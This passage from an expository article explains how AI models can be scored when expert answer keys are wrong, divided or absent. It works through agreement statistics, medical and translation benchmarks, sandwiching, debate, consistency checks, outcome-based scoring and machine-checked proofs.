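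The effect on answer quality was less consistent. On a conversation test scored out of ten by GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral-7B trained with the tie-aware method did best with no ties in its training data, scoring 6.74, and fell to 6.24 when 30 percent of the pairs were ties. Llama 3-8B did best with 20 percent ties. Even without ties, the tie-aware method beat ordinary DPO on Mistral by 6.74 to 6.46, so part of its advantage comes from the formula rather than the extra data.

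The kind of tie may also matter. In the final version of their paper, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that including ties gave better results than DPO in translation and mathematics. According to slides by Chen, the tied translations in that experiment were pairs that different metrics ranked differently, while the mathematical ties were pairs of correct solutions to the same problem. The translation ties therefore reflect disagreement, while the mathematical ties are close to real equality, at least if only the final answer matters. The evidence supports keeping ties when using a formula designed to handle them, but it doesn't yet show which kinds are worth keeping.

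### Choosing a rule by the decision it serves

No scoring rule is best for every purpose, so the evaluator should start from how the output will be used. A linguist looking for new groupings to investigate can ignore most wrong suggestions, so a low penalty for refinements is suitable. An editor who will print the tree as established fact needs a high penalty. A clinic should score a model on the biopsies it would lead to at the clinic's own threshold.

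The evaluator can then test the rule on artificial outputs before scoring any real model:

- An *empty* output ties everything or always abstains. If it beats a useful model, the rule undervalues answers, unless errors are so harmful that silence really is better.
- An *over-detailed* output copies everything the experts settled and answers every open question at random. If it matches the exact copy, the rule lets models invent detail for free.
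- A *hedging* output gives every item the same average probabilities. If it comes close to a model that can tell clear cases from disputed ones, the rule gives too little credit for knowing the difference.

The four outputs at the start of this section already include the first two kinds. The contradiction score fails the test with the all-tied output, and the score for missed pairs fails the test with the refinement. The distance and accuracy with ties pass both tests.

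But under all four rules, as with the Dravidian split, a model that knows the right order of B and C scores the same as one that guesses wrong, however much the rule penalizes a refinement. The evaluator needs evidence from outside the reference to tell the two models apart.

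## Scoring models that know more than the experts

A model can lose points for correct answers when the experts are wrong. For example, if the answer key for 100 yes-or-no questions is wrong on ten of them, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 90%.

| Model | True accuracy | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| Makes errors independently of the experts | 95% | 86% |
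| Makes errors only where the experts do | 95% | 95% |
| Copies the experts, mistakes included | 90% | 100% |

The least accurate of these models gets the highest score. When the errors are independent, the score follows from the model's true accuracy, a, and the share of wrong answers in the key, e:

score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

The model gets credit when it and the key are both right or both wrong. If the key's error rate e is 0.1, each point of real improvement in accuracy adds only 0.8 points to the score. An evaluator who knows e can calculate the model's true accuracy from its score. For example, a score of 0.86 implies a true accuracy of (0.86 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.95.

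This correction fails if the model shares the experts' errors. If m is the model's error rate and s is the share of questions on which both the model and the key are wrong, then

score = 1 − e − m + 2s.

A model that is 95 percent accurate can therefore score from 85 to 95 percent, depending on s. Scores above 90 percent should worry the evaluator, because a model that scores 95 percent must have matched the key on at least five of the ten questions that the key gets wrong. Such shared errors are most likely when developers trained the model on answers from the same experts, or from people who learned from the same textbooks.

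Auditing the key helps, but only with errors that experts can recognize once they look again.

### Comparing the model with a held-out expert

Even a good expert would not score perfectly against an answer key made by other experts. Many evaluators therefore hold out one expert, score both that expert and the model against the remaining ones, and repeat this for each expert. This *leave-one-out* comparison gives a human baseline for the model's score.

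The *discrepancy ratio* of Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Ratio*, rests on a similar comparison:

average discrepancy between the model and an expert / average discrepancy between two experts.

A ratio below 1 means the model is closer to the experts than they are to each other. *Learn2Agree* (2021) uses agreement instead of discrepancy, so its ratio is good when it is above 1. Daks and colleagues report that, on two medical imaging tasks, their models far exceeded the average human and beat the best experts in the data.

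Whether "beat" means "were right more often" depends on the experts' errors. Suppose three experts are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently. Any two of them will disagree on 32 percent of the questions.

| Model | True accuracy | Average disagreement with an expert | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 20% | 0.63 |
| Independent errors | 95% | 23% | 0.72 |
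| A fourth expert of the same kind | 80% | 32% | 1.00 |
| Copy of the three experts' majority vote | 90% | 16% | 0.50 |

The ratio correctly ranks the two better models above a human expert, but it also ranks the copy of the majority vote above the perfect model. No model could predict the experts' random mistakes well enough to score 0.50, but a model could learn their habitual mistakes, which are the ones that matter if the experts trained together.

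Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison into a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. For questions with a fixed set of answers, it works as follows:

1. Hold out annotator j. For each item, find the share of the other annotators who gave the same answer as the model, and the share who gave the same answer as annotator j.
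2. Calculate ρ_f, the share of items on which the model does at least as well as annotator j, and ρ_h, the share on which annotator j does at least as well as the model. A tie counts towards both.
3. Use a paired t-test to decide whether ρ_f > ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the model, and the suggested values are 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
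4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance is generous enough that the model can still win, given enough items, when the expert does at least as well as the model on 85 percent of items and the model does at least as well as the expert on 70 percent. A pass against experts therefore means that the model is not much worse than each of them at agreeing with the other experts.

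One item shows what the test rewards. Three radiologists see no fracture and a fourth sees one.

| Held-out radiologist | Others who agree with the radiologist | Others who agree with a model that answers "no fracture" | Others who agree with a model that answers "fracture" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three who said "no" | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 (tie) | 1 of 3 (radiologist wins) |
| The one who said "yes" | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 (model wins) | 0 of 3 (tie) |

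A model that answers "fracture" never wins outright, even if the bone is broken. Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that the best possible model under this test gives the majority answer on every item, or the average for numerical ratings. They treat the annotators' collective answers as a stand-in for the truth, which is reasonable for a developer who wants to avoid paying for another annotator, but the test cannot identify a model that is more accurate than the annotators.

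On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models from 2024 passed under some form of prompting. Results also differed within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on questions about color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The test needs the same annotators to label the same items, which they often don't. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of items with several human answers each, replaces one human answer per item with the model's, and measures the change in agreement (Krippendorff's alpha). By default, disagreement can grow by at most a tenth. If humans alone reach an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel must exceed about 0.56 by enough to rule out chance. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or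 in 95 when each model used its best prompt.

Omar and colleagues checked the test in simulations where annotators saw the true answer with some noise. Under those conditions, a more accurate model agrees with the annotators more often, so the test works well. If the experts share a mistake, improving the model's accuracy can reduce its agreement with them, and it may fail the test.

### Dermatologists and radiologists

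*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) applied the leave-one-out method to 78 cases from a public collection of patients' own photographs. Three dermatologists had each listed up to three conditions per case. Dolphin and Knowles held out each dermatologist in turn and gave each model as many guesses as that dermatologist had made.

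| What counts as a match | Held-out dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any guess is on either colleague's list | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| First guess is on either colleague's list | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Any guess is on both colleagues' lists | 30.8% | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
| First guess is the colleagues' joint first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

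Gemini 3 Flash matches a dermatologist on the two strictest measures and falls behind on the looser ones. With 78 cases, chance alone could move these figures by several points. Dolphin and Knowles also had to reconstruct which dermatologist had named which condition, and the cases where this worked were harder than average. The models were low- and mid-priced, so stronger models may well do better.

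The more basic problem is that the human score is only 28.6 percent. If a dermatologist usually fails to match the first choice of two colleagues, a model can equal that result without being right very often. We also can't tell from agreement alone why Gemini's scores fell on all four measures when the prompt included details such as the patient's age and symptoms. The details may have made its diagnoses worse, or only made them less like the dermatologists'.

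*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* shows how much the human score depends on expert agreement about the cases. Its authors assume that a new expert follows the majority as often as the existing experts do. If three out of five experts chose an answer, a sixth should match the majority about 60 percent of the time. They tested this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists provided the reference, and three others took the test. Those three averaged 95 percent accuracy on findings where the panel was almost or fully unanimous, and 63 percent where it split three to two.

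Averaging over all cases can hide a weak model. For medical devices visible on the X-rays, such as tubes, the radiologists had an F1 score (which combines missed findings and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.98 when the panel agreed. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 0.22 lower. When the panel was split, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72, while the models averaged about 0.76. The paper therefore recommends reporting results separately by level of agreement and relying mainly on the cases where agreement is high.

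Scoring models on cases where the panel agrees is a good way to find models that are worse than experts, but it is less useful for finding better ones. A better model can only tie with a good radiologist when the panel is unanimously right, and it scores lower for giving the correct answer when the panel is unanimously wrong. A model has the most room to improve on the experts in cases where the panel is split, but the reference is least able to show improvement there.

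### Is agreement between experts a ceiling?

A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, although researchers sometimes treat the experts' agreement rate as the highest score a model could achieve. The three experts who were each right 80 percent of the time agree with each other on 68 percent of questions, but a perfect model agrees with each of them on 80 percent.

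Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, use this difference to look for models that are more accurate than people when nobody has the true answers. They prove two limits.

The average person's true accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement between two people. If two people are each right with probability a, independently of each other, they are both right with probability a², so they agree at least that often. In the example, the square root of 0.68 is 0.82, slightly above the true 0.80. The limit still holds if people tend to be right on the same questions, because that makes them agree more.

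The model's true accuracy is at least its agreement with the majority vote, provided that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one.

If the model's lower limit is above the people's upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average person.

| Task | Upper limit for the average person | Lower limit for the best model |
|---|---|---|
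| Inference between sentences | 0.879 | 0.919 |
| Sentiment, positive or negative | 0.939 | 0.971 |
| Sentiment, five levels | 0.660 | 0.591 |

After allowing for sampling error, Xu and colleagues were more than 99.9 percent confident about the inference result but at most 62 percent confident about the sentiment result.

The inference result is less secure than that figure suggests, because the confidence was calculated as if the assumptions were true. The model that copied the faulty key at the start of this section breaks the assumption about wrong majorities, since it agrees with the key 100 percent of the time but is 90 percent accurate. Xu and colleagues confirmed their assumptions on artificial tasks, where people and models judged which color or shape was most common in a picture. But those models had learned from computer-generated pictures, whereas the inference models had learned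 from human answers and could have picked up human mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions against a small set of true answers where possible. Their method also requires each item to have one true answer, which many inference questions may lack, as the lasting splits in the ChaosNLI data suggest.

Incomplete evidence limits how accurate a model can be. If 60 percent of patients whose photographs look a certain way have hemangioma and 40 percent have melanoma, no model that sees only the photograph can be right more than 60 percent of the time on those cases. Statisticians call the lowest possible error rate the *Bayes error*. For yes-or-no questions, it is the smaller of the two probabilities, averaged over all cases, which here is 40 percent. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026)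 develops ways to estimate it from soft labels. The estimate is only as good as those labels. A 60–40 split among dermatologists isn't the same as a 60 percent chance of hemangioma, and a model may notice a feature that none of them uses.

For questions about the meaning of a text, it may be wrong to treat human judgment as more authoritative than a model's. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and classified the same texts themselves using the same instructions. Apart from one older model, the language models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other, and the models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that also divided the humans. When the researchers clarified one vague set of instructions, agreement rose among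 the humans and between humans and models.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that human labels shouldn't automatically be treated as correct when a human and a model disagree. That is reasonable when the instructions leave the answer open. But the result shows only that the models are interchangeable with these coders. Both could be wrong, and the comparison can't detect a misreading they share.

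### When metrics outrank human raters

In machine translation, the human reference already limits what an evaluation can show. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) ranked human raters alongside automatic metrics. The best metrics often ranked level with the humans or above them.

A calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose the reference scores correlate at 0.8 with the translations' true quality, and all errors are independent.

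| Rater or metric | Correlation with true quality | Expected correlation with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect metric | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Very good metric | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Another human, as good as the reference rater | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Both metrics rank above the human because they are better, but a mediocre metric could also reach 0.76 by sharing the reference rater's habits, such as marking down a certain style. Once a metric outranks the humans, researchers can't tell from its rank whether it is better or only shares those habits. Further progress also becomes hard to measure, because only 0.04 separates a very good metric from a perfect one. Proietti and colleagues ask whether researchers can still measure improvements reliably.

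The ranking also depends on the statistic. When Dilanni and Deutsch treated human scores for English–German as metrics, the humans ranked first under Pairwise Difference Pearson but not under calibrated accuracy, so the way ties are counted may partly explain why humans appear to do worse than metrics.

One response is to improve the human scores. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, conclude that the field needs high-quality annotations from skilled linguists as well as better procedures. According to Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025*, Google researchers had a rater correct existing error markings, which gave better annotations for less than twice the cost. The existing markings can come from a person or a program. If they come from a program, the reference may be biased towards how that program marks errors, so an evaluator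 shouldn't use it to compare that program with humans.

### When the model is right and the key is wrong

Theoretical physics is a clearer case of models correcting experts, because a calculation can be checked. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists. A typical problem would take a leading expert up to about a day, and each has a numerical answer that is very hard to guess.

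With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In every one of these cases, the corrected solution matched the model's answer. No model solved the remaining problem, whose intended solution involves some play on the wording.

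The original key would have understated the model's ability, and it would have understated the best model's ability the most, since a weaker one would probably have failed those problems anyway. As in the audits of other physics benchmarks, the experts rechecked only the solutions where the model disagreed with the key, so they would have missed any error that the model and the expert shared.

Such shared errors are much less likely here than on yes-or-no questions, where any two wrong answers are the same. Two faulty calculations will rarely produce the same long number, so agreement is strong evidence that both are right, unless they relied on the same faulty source. Chandra and colleagues mention one way that could happen, because some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems.

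Two of the problems also left a convention unspecified. The team accepted each convention the models had used, so each problem in effect had a response set instead of a single answer.

*PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark built from physics papers, notes that numerical agreement alone does not establish that a derivation is valid. The corrections in TheoPhysEval depended on experts who could recognize their mistakes, but scalable oversight is also meant for cases where experts can't.

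### Holding the experts back

*Sandwiching* is a way to practise supervising models that know more than the experts. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than its non-expert supervisors, but experts can still judge the results. The non-experts try to get correct answers with the model's help, and the experts' answers stay hidden until the end. The score measures how well the supervision method works more than how capable the model is.

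Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), using exam questions from many subjects and questions about long texts that participants had little time to read. People who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the model did alone. The model was weak by today's standards, but the experiment showed that such a test is practical.

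Suppose that experts can answer 80 of 100 questions and leave 20 open. Non-experts get 50 of the 80 right alone and 65 with the model, so the method closes half of the gap between them and the experts. If the model's help changed participants' answers on only six of the open questions, its benefit over all 100 is between 9 and 21 correct answers. The evaluator can therefore still show that the method helped overall. But the test can't show whether it helped on the open questions, which most resemble the ones that scalable oversight is for.

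Scoring the open questions against the experts' vote shares would not solve this, because it rewards non-experts for predicting the experts' opinions. An error in the answer key has a similar effect. If the model is right about ten questions out of 100 that the experts get wrong, a method that persuades people to accept the model's answers scores at most 90 percent, while a method that steers them back to the conventional view can score 100.

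### Debate

In *debate*, two models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws. They measure how often the judge picks the right answer on questions with known answers.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. Weaker language models acting as judges chose correctly 76 percent of the time after a debate and 48 percent without help. This is good evidence that debate can transfer information from a model that has it to a judge who doesn't, and weaker evidence about problems where the judge has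 all the information but can't follow the reasoning.

The known answers also came from people who had read the story. If those readers disagree about a character's motive, there is no right verdict to score the judge against. Forcing the judge to pick a winner then makes the problem worse, because one debater will usually be more persuasive and may convince the judge. When a photograph doesn't contain enough information to tell hemangioma from melanoma, a good debate should end with the judge knowing that.

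An evaluator can test for this by including some questions known to be unanswerable from the evidence and allowing a verdict of "not settled". The judge could also report a probability, which the evaluator would grade with the Brier score where an answer exists. If a judge is 95 percent certain on questions that experts have good reason to leave open, it has learned something false from the debate, whichever side won.

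### Checking a model's answers against each other

Evaluators can find some errors without an answer key. If a model gives a 70 percent chance that a law will pass and a 50 percent chance that it won't, at least one number is wrong. In a *consistency check*, evaluators ask the model logically related questions and count the contradictions among its answers.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for contradictions in models' answers in areas where people can't easily judge those answers. They found that a chess program far stronger than any human gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get worse and then better, although a record can only improve.

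The same approach works for language family trees. If a tree separates languages a and b from c and d, and also separates a and b from c and e, it must separate a and b from d and e. If a model answers questions about four languages at a time and its answers break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, even if linguists know nothing about how the five languages are related.

Contradictions also give a lower limit on the error rate. If the evaluator asks 100 separate pairs of questions and finds a contradiction in 30, at least 30 of the 200 answers (15 percent) are wrong. Contradictions don't give an upper limit, because a model can be wrong without contradicting itself, for example if it repeats every error in a textbook or always splits the Dravidian family in the same wrong way.

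Consistency checks therefore still work when the experts leave a question open, but they can only rule answers out. They also require questions with a fixed meaning. For example, a model does not contradict itself if it calls the "Cheesehead" sentence harmless in an American setting and derogatory in a Dutch one.

Disagreement between models is a related signal, and Nakamura and colleagues propose using it to choose which texts people should review. Agreement is a less reliable signal, because models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes.

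### Problems that nobody has solved

A benchmark of unsolved problems has no expert answers for a model to copy. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 open questions from the literature of mathematics and theoretical physics, each with the background and earlier progress that a researcher would need. It selects problems for which someone could check the decisive steps of a proposed solution fairly clearly. *HorizonMath*, another benchmark, includes only open problems whose solutions a computer can check automatically.

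These tests measure whether a model can go beyond what experts know, which an ordinary answer key can't do. They work because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. For example, anyone can confirm a factorization by multiplying the factors, even if nobody had been able to find them.

That requirement also excludes unsolved problems like the Dravidian split, because linguists could not decisively check a proposed solution. It excludes photographs that dermatologists disagree about for the same reason. A high score on problems with checkable answers is therefore limited evidence about a model's judgment on problems without them. A low score is also hard to interpret, because some of the problems may be too hard for anyone to solve, and a failed attempt may still contain useful progress.

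### Waiting for the outcome

Some questions that experts can't settle have answers that become known later. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious mole was melanoma, and an election shows which forecast was better. The evaluator records the model's probabilities, waits for the outcome, and applies a proper scoring rule. The evaluator can score the experts the same way, so a model that predicts more accurately than they do will score higher.

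The main drawback of scoring models against outcomes is delay, since developers may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. Decisions can also determine which outcomes anyone sees. If a clinic takes biopsies only from patients whom the model considers at risk, it will quickly find the false alarms but may not learn of missed melanomas for years. For some questions, such as how the speakers of the ancestral Dravidian language separated, nobody will ever observe the outcome.

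*Backtesting* avoids the delay by comparing a model's output with past events that the model did not have access to. Someone still has to decide what happened. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, a professional annotation team and one of the researchers read abstracts and labelled 90 items with categories such as "answered" and "not addressed". Their agreement was barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.17).

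Agreement between the study's AI judge and the professional team was 0.26. That was slightly higher than the other human's agreement with the team, but that human was not an expert, and 0.26 is still far too low to rely on. Two leading models from different companies had an agreement of 0.60 with each other. They may have found a meaning in the categories that the humans applied inconsistently, or they may share a way of reading abstracts that no expert would accept. The later papers had become available with time, but it was still unclear whether they answered anything.

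### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a computer can do the final check instead of an expert. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. This works however long the proof is and whether or not a human could have found it.

Chandra and colleagues list several important open problems that AI agents have solved, some of them with formal proofs. One is the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down after a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a formal proof that they can. Another is a long-standing conjecture in *percolation*, the study of randomly connected grids, that there is no infinite connected region at the exact density above which one appears. In some cases, the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical training.

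When a computer can check a proof, experts don't need to agree on the answer. Even if half of all mathematicians had expected a conjecture to be false, a checked proof would settle it, and a benchmark could award full marks without consulting them. Experts still have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. A mistake in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one, and the computer will accept a proof of the easy version. Experts can usually check the statement much faster than the proof, because even a very long proof can have a short statement.

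The method doesn't work when experts can't agree on what would count as an answer. For example, nobody can write a formal definition of a toxic comment that everyone would accept. A computer could prove which branching of the Dravidian language tree is most probable under a given model of how vocabulary changes, but linguists would still have to decide whether to believe the model.
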